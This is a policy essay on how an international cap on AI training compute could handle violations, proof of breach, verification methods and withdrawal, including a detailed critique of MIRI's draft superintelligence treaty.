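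Official endorsement is probably the best evidence of the four. A government that hides a forbidden run, or insists that the run was below the cap, still accepts that the cap exists. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way about customary law in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, holding that a state confirms a rule more than it weakens it when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within the rule. An open announcement by 12 governments that the cap no longer applied to anyone would be much stronger evidence of disuse than 12 secret runs.

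The table compares several possible rules, assuming that the violators have openly exceeded the cap for a year. The last three rules would apply only if the parties had written them into the agreement.

| Rule | 12 small parties violate | A violates | A and B violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each complying party may suspend for itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ends through desuetude | Only if all 40 accept it | Only if all 40 accept it | Only if all 40 accept it |
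| Ends if a quarter of the parties violate | Yes | No | No |
| Ends if holders of a third of the chips violate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ends only if both of those thresholds are met | No | No | No |

None of the automatic rules works well. Counting parties would end an agreement that still covered 94% of the chips, yet keep it in force after A and B had abandoned it. Counting chips would let A end it alone. Requiring both thresholds avoids these early endings, but the agreement would remain in force even if states with 80% of the chips ignored it.

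It would be better to use the measures to call a vote:

> If a quarter of the parties, or parties holding a third of the regulated chips, have exceeded the cap with their governments' open approval for six months, the other parties shall meet within 14 days. They may end the agreement if two-thirds of them, holding two-thirds of their combined chips, vote to do so.

The violators would have no vote, so they could not legalize their own conduct. If A were the violator, B would hold 60% of the remaining chips, and ending the agreement would require the votes of 26 of the 39 complying states, including B. If the 12 small parties were the violators, A could also block termination. If A and B both violated the cap, the 38 small parties would decide. They might well keep the agreement, if only so they could keep calling the two large states violators.

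### How a known threshold can start a rush

An automatic threshold would also give parties a reason to violate. Suppose the agreement ended as soon as 12 parties had exceeded the cap, and 11 already had. Each of the other 29 would know that one more violation would release everyone from the cap. A state that waited for that violation would begin its training run weeks behind any state that had started early. The twelfth violator would risk very little, because the agreement would end almost as soon as its run passed the cap, and the rest of the run would be lawful. It would still be responsible for its breach under Article 70.

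The rush could begin well before the eleventh violation. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot regardless, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who would have joined after one rioter instead waits for two, only one person riots. Governments may similarly differ in how many violators they will tolerate before they violate the cap too. A government that would otherwise have tolerated 20 violators has a reason to violate the cap at 10 or 11 if it knows that the agreement ends at 12. Publishing a threshold can therefore lead states to follow one another into violation when they otherwise would not have.

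A could also pay other parties to commit the violations it needed. A run that just passes the cap takes 10,000 H100 chips about 29 days, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, each run would cost about $14 million. A could pay 12 small parties to conduct one run each for less than $170 million in total, and the agreement would end without A exceeding the cap itself.

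Governments prepare for limits to end. Britain laid down two new battleships on January 1, 1937, the day after the naval treaties' ban on starting new ones expired. This was lawful, and Britain had known the date for years. If an AI agreement instead ended once violations reached a threshold, nobody would know the date in advance, and each government would have to guess how close the others were to starting the restricted work.

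This is a point in favor of general treaty law, which sets no number for states to race toward. Calling a vote reduces the danger but does not remove it. A government that expected the others to end the agreement might start training before they met, and would lose only its vote. The parties could make an early start less attractive by allowing the same meeting to raise the cap, as the naval powers did with their battleship limit in 1938. A state that had begun a huge training run expecting no limits could then be violating the new cap.

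## How much proof a finding of violation needs

A vote on ending an agreement is easy to justify when governments openly exceed the cap. But most violators would deny exceeding it, so the other parties would have to decide how sure they need to be before they respond.

### Detection, proof and response

In January 1961, when negotiators were arguing mostly about how to detect cheating, RAND analyst Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" He wrote that "detecting violations is not enough" (reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). In his view, whether a violator gains in the end depends only on the political and military consequences.

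Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already listed what those consequences might be. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically. It may also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. If B broke the example agreement, A could restore the situation by training an equally large model, or go further by cutting off B's supply of chips. Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called what happens after detection the fundamental question about compliance.

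Proof comes between detection and response, and any of the three steps can fail. A government has detected a violation when its own analysts are convinced, but it has proved one only when it convinces people who have no reason to trust it. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. The announcement made detection and proof unnecessary, but the response failed. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% the size of Britain's. In the INF dispute, the United States detected a violation and responded to it, but showed the public little proof.

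### Three inspections or seven

Governments have rarely insisted on certainty. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

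An invented example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections a year might have mattered. Suppose that 50 natural tremors a year look like explosions and that inspectors choose among the suspicious events at random. If the Soviet Union carried out one secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If it carried out ten tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 43% and 74%. Real inspectors would choose more cleverly, but even seven inspections would probably miss a single test, and even three would make a long series of tests risky. The right number of inspections therefore depended on how many secret tests it would take to make a violation important.

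The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a number of inspections, and the test-ban treaty of summer 1963 left out underground tests, the one kind that needed inspectors.

American officials later turned this kind of judgment into a standard. In 1988 the arms negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification of the INF Treaty was effective if the United States could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance in Europe, so the treaty did not have to make hiding them impossible. Critics worried that a rival could accumulate violations that were each insignificant. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker said verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

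Nitze's standard is hard to apply to a compute cap. A military officer can estimate what 50 extra missiles would do in a war, but nobody can predict with much confidence what a model trained with ten times the permitted operations could do. It might be only slightly better at writing software, or it might be extremely dangerous.

The standard also requires detecting a violation early enough to respond. The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if a state diverts plutonium or highly enriched uranium that it could use in a bomb without much further processing. Inspectors looking for a 29-day training run would need to be about as quick. But a state still has to build the bomb after diverting plutonium, while a training run ends with a finished model.

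### What courts have asked for

No general rule of international law fixes how much proof a finding of breach needs. The International Court of Justice has tended to require more proof for more serious charges, without always saying how much.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid them. The court still found Albania responsible, because the minelaying could not have escaped the notice of Albania's coastal lookouts and Albania had not warned the ships. The court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the direct evidence lay, but the indirect evidence had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". A similar allowance would matter a great deal for AI, where nearly all the direct evidence of a forbidden run would be inside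 the violator's data centers.

The United States did worse in the Oil Platforms case of 2003. It had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1988 after an American warship hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Other mines found in the area had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not accept that it justified the attack. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court had never explained what standard of proof it was using.

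The parties to an agreement can avoid part of this problem by changing what has to be proved. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board may act if the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, without having to show that a bomb program exists. A compute agreement could similarly treat an unexplained gap in the records as non-compliance. That would make evasion much harder, but it would also catch governments that had only kept poor records, so the penalty for a gap should be smaller than the penalty for a forbidden run.

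### Evidence that is costly to show

A government may have very good evidence and still not want to show it. Publishing a satellite photograph reveals the satellite's resolution. Playing a recorded telephone call lets the violator know which line to stop using, and releasing a stolen document may lead to the arrest of whoever copied it. At the UN Security Council in September 1983, the United States played recordings of the Soviet pilot who had shot down a Korean airliner. A Japanese listening post had intercepted the pilot's transmissions, and the Soviet military reportedly changed its radio practices afterward, so Japan lost a valuable source.

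The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. They argue that an international body can ease it by receiving secret evidence, checking it and reporting only the conclusion. The IAEA did something close to this in February 1993, when it showed its board American satellite photographs of the two sites that North Korea would not let the agency inspect. North Korea appeared to have disguised the sites, and the board demanded access. Only a fairly small group saw the photographs, and the demand came from the agency rather than from Washington.

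The weakness of this arrangement is that people who can't see the evidence have to trust those who can. If most of the evidence against B came from A's spies, B would say that A was using the inspectors, and might sometimes be right. Disclosing the evidence does not guarantee that it is accurate, either. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted calls and showed satellite pictures to the Security Council to prove that Iraq was hiding forbidden weapons, but many of his main claims were false.

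Inspections also create a risk for the state that admits them. According to Daley's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because access that reassures a rival about compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring can prove compliance without exposing too much. For some weapons no such level exists, so two governments will race even if both would prefer a limit.

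Iraq had some reason to fear inspections in the 1990s. American intelligence agencies used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq obstructed inspectors even at places where it turned out to have no forbidden weapons, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

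An inspector who could prove what B's training run did might also learn B's training methods, and would certainly learn the location of the buildings that A would want to destroy in a war. Daley adds that AI could worsen this conflict between proof and secrecy over time. Better software lets inspectors detect more violations in the same records, but also infer more secrets from them. Governments would respond by handing over less, which would leave more doubt, and opponents at home would use that doubt to demand more access.

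He may be too pessimistic about the technology. An inspector cannot check a warhead without going near it, but some cryptographic methods let an inspector check a single fact about a computer's records without seeing the rest. If those methods worked against a determined government, negotiators would have more room to reach an agreement than they have usually had with weapons.

### What others could learn about a training run

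Suppose party A suspects that party B has trained a model with 10^26 operations. Party A would need evidence that B had enough chips, used them for training, and exceeded the agreement's cap in doing so.

Chip tracking mainly provides evidence of whether B had enough chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because only a few companies can make advanced chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on tracking, along with checks on what the chips are used for.

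A small error in the count could be serious. If B had a million H100s and the count missed 1% of them, 10,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for a forbidden training run. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at a plant that separates 8 tons of plutonium a year, where a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid, but smugglers can move them, and the first count would have to include all the chips that companies had bought before anyone kept track.

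Physical inspections could begin immediately, and cameras could confirm that no counted chips left a declared data center. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. But an inspector looking at 50,000 chips cannot see whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means whatever sent it is less than 150 kilometers from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to show that it is the right chip. If B's engineers extracted the key, they could move the chip and leave an ordinary computer to answer in its place.

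Records of what a chip has computed would be more useful. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip saves occasional snapshots of the chip's memory. Both sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the work B had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

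Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared run. Suppose B divides its record of a run into 1,000 pieces and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60 pieces chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one false piece. They would need to do this in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak B's secrets, which may be hard to arrange. Repeated calculations on AI chips often differ slightly for innocent reasons, such as the order in which a chip adds numbers. Inspectors must therefore accept small differences, and a cheater can try to keep its false results within that margin.

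Repeating declared work shows whether the declaration is true but does not rule out other work, so inspectors would also have to add up the time that B's chips could have spent on something else. A million chips provide almost 9 billion chip-hours a year, so B could fit the 7 million that a forbidden run needs into 0.08% of its capacity. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.92% of that capacity, which no inspector could do. In practice, B could not easily combine spare minutes on thousands of unrelated machines into one run, but research on distributed training is making this easier.

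A more modest method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that are training a model constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips that only produce text for users need to send much less to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check the cables without having to read any of B's code. This would prevent a large training run rather than prove that one had happened, and B would have to accept that those chips were nearly useless for training.

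The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, adds two ideas in a 2026 report. Meters could record how much power a data center draws, and the pattern could indicate what kind of work it is doing. An AI system that both sides trusted could also read B's secret files, report only whether B had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of them. A government that wanted to cheat would try to disguise the power pattern. The AI inspector would need to be more trustworthy than today's models, since it would be deciding whether a major power had broken a treaty.

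Insiders may still be the best source of evidence. A huge training run needs many engineers, and one of them can reveal what the run was for. Satellite images never settled whether the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, fled to Britain in 1989 and described an enormous secret weapons program, which Russia partly admitted in 1992. But informants can also lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball invented mobile weapons laboratories, and Colin Powell repeated his story in his 2003 speech to the UN Security Council.

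Of these methods, only informants and chip tracking would help much in finding a data center that B never declared. The Institute for Progress thinks intelligence agencies would have to find such sites using satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted messages and spies. That brings back the problem that states don't want to show evidence gathered this way.

### What one alarm is worth

All these methods can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. How much an alarm proves depends on both error rates and on how likely the violation was beforehand. The following calculation is only an illustration because nobody has measured the real rates.

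Suppose that 5% of parties cheat in a given year, that monitoring catches 80% of those that do, and that it wrongly accuses 5% of those that comply. Out of 2,000 such cases, 100 parties cheat and 1,900 comply. Monitoring raises an alarm for 80 of the cheaters and 95 of the innocent parties. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

80 / (80 + 95) ≈ 46%

So most alarms from a method that sounds fairly accurate would be false. A single alarm would not show that a violation was more likely than not, much less leave no room for reasonable doubt.

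Now suppose that inspectors require alarms from two methods whose errors have nothing to do with each other. Both methods catch 64 of the 100 cheaters, and both wrongly accuse about 4.75 of the 1,900 innocent parties:

64 / (64 + 4.75) ≈ 93%

The second alarm helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If half of the innocent parties that set off one method also set off the other, the figure drops to 57%. The United States made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when it accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Several Soviet tests had looked too large, and each seemed to confirm the others, but all the estimates shared the same error. The hard rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the ground in Nevada, so explosions of the same size looked bigger there. In 1988 the two governments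 let each other's scientists measure an explosion at their test sites, which helped to settle the matter. The same problem could arise under an AI agreement if two methods both relied on records from one manufacturer's chips.

Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If monitoring caught 95% of cheaters instead of 80%, a single alarm would still be correct only half the time. Keeping detection at 80% but wrongly accusing 1% of innocent parties instead of 5% would make an alarm correct 81% of the time.

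False alarms also become more likely as the number of parties grows. If 40 parties all comply and each has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 87%.

Governments can also honestly disagree about what the same alarm means. A government that thought there was a 1% chance of cheating should now put it at 14%, while one that started at 30% should put it at 87%. More evidence would eventually bring their estimates together, but a single alarm during a 29-day run probably would not.

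### Whether anyone can verify Chinese compliance

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May and still co-chairs his council of science and technology advisers, argued in September 2026 that, unlike in the Cold War, nobody could check whether China was keeping an AI commitment. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he predicted that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused.

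His claim is close to the truth about the available technology. The Institute for Progress writes that none of its four proposed technologies is mature, and that by optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of the problem. Jeremie Harris, a founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, wants the United States to prepare for an emergency deal with China. But he too says, in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm with confidence that China has halted does not exist today.

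Researchers had published most of their answers before Sacks spoke. The best one is that governments can use human inspectors where they lack monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if the agreements were needed very soon, provided that countries allowed enough access. The Institute for Progress expects that a reliable agreement made today would require large-scale inspections or even closing data centers. The main obstacle may therefore be getting Beijing to admit American inspectors and American companies to admit Chinese ones. Sacks could reasonably predict that neither will happen, but similar political predictions about the Soviet Union were wrong. Moscow refused most on-site inspection for decades before accepting it in the INF Treaty.

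Engineers also reply that the tools are coming. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026) describes a pilot system that repeats calculations from a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies build these tools, so they have an incentive to be optimistic, and checking one rack is far easier than checking a million chips. The Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. This would be especially useful because it could begin to replace invented error rates with real ones.

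What the parties would have to verify also matters. A promise to "slow down AI" would be almost impossible to check. The training cap is easier to check because it limits the number of operations run on physical machines. Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* acknowledges that distinguishing benign AI work from dangerous work is hard.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if the parties agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. But a government that distrusts the other side needs better monitoring. Suppose Sacks thinks there is a 50% chance that China would cheat. With the error rates used above, a year without an alarm would lower this to 17%, which would do little to reassure him. Lowering it to 5% would require monitoring that catches 95% of cheaters. Someone who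 started at 5% would be at about 1% after a year without an alarm, even with the original error rates. Sacks and his critics may therefore disagree more about how likely China is to cheat than about how well the monitoring technology works.

### How easily an alarm should end the agreement

If the parties respond to every alarm, they will punish innocent states and may destroy the agreement over an error, but waiting for near-certainty makes cheating safer. A simple model of repeated cooperation, also with illustrative numbers, shows the tradeoff between these dangers.

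Suppose a party gains L a year from the agreement, compared with having none. Each year an alarm sounds with probability a if the party complies and with the higher probability b if it cheats. An alarm ends cooperation permanently. The discount factor d measures how much the party cares about the future, so with d = 0.9 a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit now.

Let V be the total value of the agreement to a party that always complies. It receives L this year, and with probability 1 − a the agreement survives and is worth V again next year:

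V = L + d(1 − a)V

Solving for V gives

V = L / (1 − d(1 − a))

Cheating for a year brings an extra gain g, but it raises the chance of losing the agreement from a to b. The expected cost is d(b − a)V, so cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ d(b − a)L / (1 − d(1 − a))

A party that planned to cheat every year would face the same limit, because it would be repeating the same bad bargain. The results for d = 0.9 and L = 1 are as follows.

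| What ends the agreement | False alarm rate (a) | Detection rate (b) | Average years until a false alarm | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trigger | 20% | 95% | 5 | 2.4 |
| Middle trigger | 5% | 80% | 20 | 4.7 |
| Lax trigger | 1% | 50% | 100 | 4.0 |
| Two independent alarms, each at the middle rates | 0.25% | 64% | 400 | 5.6 |

The strict trigger catches the most cheaters but deters cheating the least. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 75 percentage points under both the strict and the middle trigger, but under the strict one a false alarm will probably destroy the agreement within a few years, so a party has less to lose by cheating. The lax trigger protects the agreement better but misses half the cheaters. Requiring two independent alarms works best here, even though it misses more than a third of cheaters.

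The model covers the monitoring of only one party. If any alarm about any of 40 parties ended the agreement for everyone, a false alarm would occur in 87% of years even if all of them complied. If one party cheated, the yearly chance of an alarm would rise to 97%. The largest gain from cheating that the agreement could deter would fall from 4.7 to about 0.1, because the agreement would almost certainly end soon whether or not that party cheated. This is a strong reason not to let one unconfirmed alarm release every party.

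The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published the best-known model of this kind in 1984, about companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Each company sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so it can't tell whether a low price means that somebody is cheating or that customers are buying less. When the price falls low enough, the companies start a price war, which lasts for a fixed time before they cooperate again. In the model no company cheats, so every price war is a response to weak demand. The companies still have to fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

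If an alarm under the middle trigger suspended the agreement for five years instead of ending it, the agreement would be worth 8.4 to a complying party instead of 6.9. But suspension would deter only violations that gain the violator 2.3 or less, so it would be the better choice only if the temptation was small.

George Downs and David Rocke applied similar reasoning to arms races and trade. In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), they argue that a trade agreement can work better with limited penalties, because a government under unusual pressure at home can then break a rule for a while, accept the penalty and return to compliance without ending the whole agreement. This makes sense for a tariff, which a government can remove later, but it is a poor model for a cap on training, because a government that breaks the cap keeps what it has trained even after it returns to compliance.

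### When one violation wins a lasting lead

The formula assumes that a violator still needs the agreement afterward. It fails if one forbidden model gives its owner a permanent lead, because the owner then no longer wants the cooperation it would lose. The detection rate b hardly matters if the violation is detected only after the model is complete.

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead" (quoted in Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Daley notes that a government that expected to gain such a lead would have little reason even to accept monitoring.

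In this case, deterrence depends on the chance that the others stop the run before it finishes. Suppose a permanent lead is worth 5 a year, or 50 in total at the same discount factor, and a failed attempt leaves the violator with nothing. Since complying under the middle trigger is worth 6.9, the others would have to stop at least 86% of attempts in time. If the lead were worth ten times as much, they would have to stop nearly 99%. Monitoring that catches 80% of cheaters at some point during the year falls well short of either threshold.

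Iklé's point about consequences still helps a little. If the others could impose a further loss of 20 on a violator whose run they had stopped, they would need to stop only 62% of attempts in the first example. The violator would also have to believe that they would impose it.

Any lead may well be temporary. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and openly available models have been about eight months behind the best American ones. But their developers were free to train whatever they could afford. Parties complying with a cap could catch up only by exceeding it themselves, and they might start months late.

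The parties could respond to this danger by asking for less proof before steps that they can reverse, and for much more before steps that they cannot. For example:

> If inspectors report a credible sign of a training run above the cap, the party concerned shall pause the computers in question within 24 hours and admit inspectors within three days. The computers may resume if the inspectors find no violation. Refusing to pause or to admit inspectors is itself a violation.

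A 46% chance of a violation would easily justify a pause. At the rental price assumed earlier, stopping 100,000 chips for three days costs about $14 million, which an innocent party could tolerate. The inspectors, not a rival government, would have to decide which signs of a violation were credible. Otherwise, A could keep interrupting B's lawful work. The same 46% would be a very poor reason for A to train a forbidden model, since A could not undo that if the alarm proved false.

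## What draft AI treaties say about violation and exit

None of the main proposals for limiting AI training defines which violations would release the other parties from their own limits, and one has no rules on leaving.

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that if anyone builds such an AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. MIRI offers the draft as an example and expects governments to negotiate the details.

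### The MIRI agreement's limits

The MIRI agreement sorts training runs by size:

- Nobody may conduct a run above 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the cap in the example agreement.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

Further training of an existing model has its own limit of 10^23 operations.

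Some developers had gone well beyond these limits by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The limits are low because algorithms keep improving. They reflect an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third every year. The head of the agreement's technical body could also lower the limits overnight in an emergency, for 30 days at first. A lawful training run could therefore become a violation partway through, and the agreement has no rule for that case.

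Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored building. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. A university could therefore lawfully own an unmonitored cluster and use it to break the approval rule in less than three weeks.

That could have serious consequences. Under Article II, AI development that violates the limits on training and that the technical body has not authorized "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". It is unclear whether these limits include the 10^22 threshold for approval. If they do, the agreement would treat the university as if it were trying to build superintelligence.

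The articles on definitions, disputes, enforcement and withdrawal do not define material breach. The presumption partly fills this gap by treating every forbidden run as a violation of the agreement's main duty, to refrain from developing superintelligence. A court would probably call any such run a material breach, even if the developer had miscounted and exceeded the limit by 1%. A party that discovers a forbidden run on its own territory must report and halt it, but the text leaves unclear whether a prompt halt rebuts the presumption.

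If a forbidden run is a material breach, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would let the other parties suspend the agreement for themselves and train large models too. The authors can hardly want that, since they think a superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it. One more sentence could prevent it:

> A violation by one party does not release any other party from the limits on training.

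Article 60 allows such a clause, but governments might hesitate to sign it. Each would promise to hold back even if a rival raced ahead, and would have to trust that the others could stop the rival.

### Who would judge compliance

An Executive Council governs the MIRI agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Other parties can complain and ask for inspections, but they have no vote.

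A party that suspects another of a violation notifies the accused party and the council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the council can examine the evidence and order an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the agreement calls protective actions.

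These deadlines are much shorter than the Vienna Convention's three months, but they may still be too long. A party with 10,000 H100s would need about three days for a run of 10^24 operations. It could pass the limit before it had to answer a complaint made on the day it started, and the council has no deadline.

The consensus rule is the bigger weakness, because it lets the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory and presumably also a finding against itself. To compensate, the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, and each also runs its own verification. If A and B from the example agreement were the two council members, A might have excellent evidence against B and still be unable to get a formal finding.

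An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have avoided this problem. It appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect. The council decides by majority, so eight members could order an inspection in the United States or find China in violation.

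The two versions also differ on amendments. Under the website draft, an amendment fails if any party rejects it. The later text lets the council amend the agreement by itself, so the United States and China could together raise or abolish the limits without any other party's consent. Both versions have the same presumption about superintelligence and the same rules on withdrawal.

A council that can outvote the two leading AI powers would be better at finding violations, but those powers would be less likely to accept it. The stated reason for the later design is that it reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". The later text is also less clearly a treaty, because it says each party "does not develop" superintelligence, where the website draft says "shall not develop".

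### Military force and the UN Charter

Article XII of the MIRI agreement lets a party take protective actions if there is credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The party may sabotage computers, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military means. It can target another party, a state that has left, or a state that never joined.

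The article requires the action to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

The council does not have to make a finding before a party acts. The standard of "credible evidence" is also almost the same as the "credible information" required for an inspection. That seems far too low for an air strike, which may kill people and start a war, whereas an innocent party loses only a few days to an inspection. The council reviews each action afterward, but the United States or China could block any criticism of its own strike.

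There is also a legal objection. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (Koplow 2016) discusses the same problem for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. If a permanent member vetoed action against a violator, a concerned state might attack on its own. Koplow writes that this would be inconsistent with existing international law, even if most parties to the treaty welcomed it. One remedy he considers is to "contract around" the Security Council, which is roughly what Article XII attempts.

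One could argue that a party to the MIRI agreement has consented in advance to strikes on its own data centers, although the UN Charter takes priority over any conflicting treaty. A state that has left could argue that its consent ended when it withdrew. A state that never joined has not consented, and other states cannot waive its rights.

Article XII relies on self-defense. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the speed and scale of the danger may require a state to act first. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. Even *Non-forcible Measures and the Law of Self-defence*, which argues for a broad right that includes measures short of force, describes it as a right to repel an armed attack.

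In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq and claimed self-defense, on the grounds that Iraq might use the reactor to make bombs. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. A government that bombed a data center could argue that its case was different because a superintelligence would kill everyone, so the finished model would itself be the attack. Parties to the MIRI agreement would share this belief, which is in the agreement's preamble, but a country outside the agreement might think it absurd.

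Similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken, but the authors think that stating it will deter violators better and make it possible to set limits. They also point out that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They list precedents, including UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer program that reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

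These are reasonable points about how governments behave, but they do little to answer the legal objection. The Security Council had authorized the sanctions on Iran, but not the sabotage or the air strikes. The parties would have a much stronger legal case for the agreement's other main tool against outsiders, which is refusing to sell them AI chips and the machines that make them.

### Leaving without the chips

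Under Article XV of the MIRI agreement, a supreme-interests clause, a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice. It does not have to name the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw.

The conditions of withdrawal are much stricter than in arms control. During the 12 months, the departing state must help the others ensure that it cannot train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its monitored chips and its chip-making equipment abroad, under control that the council approves, or disable them permanently. It can still become a target of protective actions after it leaves.

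The authors acknowledge that this goes beyond what they could readily find in past treaties. They want barriers to withdrawal because one state's departure could start a race, and because sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. They also mention three stronger barriers that they did not include. The United States and China could install switches to shut down each other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license. The parties could also put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

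The exit would be of little use when a state would most want it. Suppose A believes B is secretly building a superintelligence, and B blocks an inspection. If A gives notice of withdrawal, it has to respect the limits for another year and then give up its chips, which might have to go to a place B approves. A would do better to remain a party and take protective action against B, or simply to stop complying.

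The authors may well accept this result, because they do not want any state to answer a rival's superintelligence by building another. But the article has no provision for a state that gives notice, waits 12 months and keeps its chips. The other states could claim that its withdrawal never took effect, and the dispute would resemble the one over North Korea.

### Banning possession or pausing after an audit

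*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023), which later writers also credit to Akash Wasil, proposed an earlier text. Its upper limit is 10^24 operations too, and it regulates smaller systems from 10^21. But parties would have to ban possessing and using any system above the upper limit, as well as developing one. The ban would have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier and which outside researchers think took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

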